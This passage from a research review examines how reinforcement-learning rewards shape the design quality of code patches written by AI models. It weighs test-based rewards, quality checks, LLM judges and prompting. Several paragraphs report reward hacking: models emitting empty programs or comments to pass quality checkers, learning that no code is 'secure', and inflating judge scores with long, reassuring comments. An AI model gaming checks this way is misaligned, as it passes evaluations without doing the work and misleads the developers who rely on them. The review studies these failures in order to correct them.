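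For the date bug, the reward would rightly favor a smaller patch over the copy patch, which adds a whole parser. But none of these experiments tested whether a model that learned to make small edits also reuses existing functions or keeps code in the right module.

### Rewarding quality directly

Rewarding more than passing tests requires a broader measure of quality. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) describes a reward that combines tests with an industry consortium's automated source-code checks. The model trained with this quality reward scored better on the checks than a control model trained without it, and expert annotators who didn't know which model had written which answer also preferred its code. This is the best evidence that a gain on a quality reward can hold up under human review. But the annotators only read and compared the answers. They didn't maintain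 the code or decide whether it fit a project.

A model can also earn quality rewards without writing useful code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes REAL, a system that rewards secure and maintainable code. When REAL's developers rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty programs or comments, in which the checker found no faults. Another system's developers found that under an all-or-nothing security reward, their model learned that writing no code is always secure. Requiring code to pass the tests before it can earn a quality reward closes this loophole.

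Even when patches must pass tests, a model can learn to raise its score from an LLM judge without writing better code. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that a judge's scores for readability and maintainability can depend on length, and it identifies no study of code that controlled for this. Stronger training increases the risk. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, a bonus of 0.2 multiplied the odds of the helper patch over the copy patch by about 7.4. If a judge mistakenly gave that bonus to a copy patch with long, reassuring comments, training would multiply the copy patch's odds by the same factor.

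Cognition and OpenAI say their training rewards code quality as well as passing tests. This suggests that both companies consider tests alone insufficient, but it isn't evidence that the additional rewards work.

Developers can also keep a reward that depends only on tests and write better tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports training on 4,889 tasks in two versions that differed only in their tests. One version used stronger tests, written to reject shortcuts that passed the original ones. The model trained on the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other model never scored above 55.5 in 350 steps. These scores measure how well the models solve tasks, and most stronger tests of behaviour would still accept the copy patch.

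### Rival explanations for poor design

The experiments help separate four possible causes of clumsy patches: rewards based only on tests, habits learned from existing code, missing knowledge of the project, and prompts that don't ask for good design.

Ke and colleagues' runs are direct evidence that a correctness-only reward can worsen edit size. It is much less clear whether this happens in commercial agents. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of leading models, GPT-5 at high effort had the largest average excess, 0.44, and passed 71% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had an excess of about 0.07 and passed 92%. Both companies probably use tests in training, so that alone can't explain the sixfold difference.

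Habit fits several results better. Zhong and colleagues had models edit their own functions and functions written by other models. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the four open models changed their own code less than other models' code, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. In one case, Olmo3 renamed another model's variable `tmp_dir` to `td` for no reason. A preference for its own style would explain that, although the experiment doesn't show whether the style came from pretraining or later training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on human fixes also made edits much smaller, without any reward based on test results.

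A similar sign appears in agents' work on whole repositories. Goel and colleagues found that 25% of the code in an agent's first fix was unneeded, compared with 29% of the code it wrote while revising a fix. Most of the excess is therefore there from the start rather than building up as the agent reacts to failing tests.

Missing project knowledge can't explain the oversized repairs in Zhu and colleagues' study, because the model was given each complete function. Missing knowledge matters more for rules that a project has never written down, although most of the violations in SWE-Gate remained when agents were told the rule.

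Weak prompting explains a good deal of the problem. When Zhu and colleagues asked 50 configurations of leading models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", all 50 made smaller edits, the average excess fell by a third, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. Smaller open models responded about as strongly, with their average excess falling from 0.176 to 0.121. The anti-slop prompt in SlopCodeBench had a similarly large effect on erosion. Prompting doesn't work for every model, though. DeepSeek-Coder's edits were slightly larger on average when Yang and colleagues asked for a minimal change, and a strict prompt didn't consistently reduce the size of Olmo3's edits.

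If a prompt gets a model to write better patches, the model already had the ability, but this doesn't explain why it wrote oversized patches by default. That default must come from some kind of training. For current commercial agents, the evidence points more towards habits and vague instructions than towards a conflict between passing tests and good design, because the same models can often design better patches on request and still pass. The training experiments suggest that rewarding only passing tests does little to correct those habits and can make them worse.
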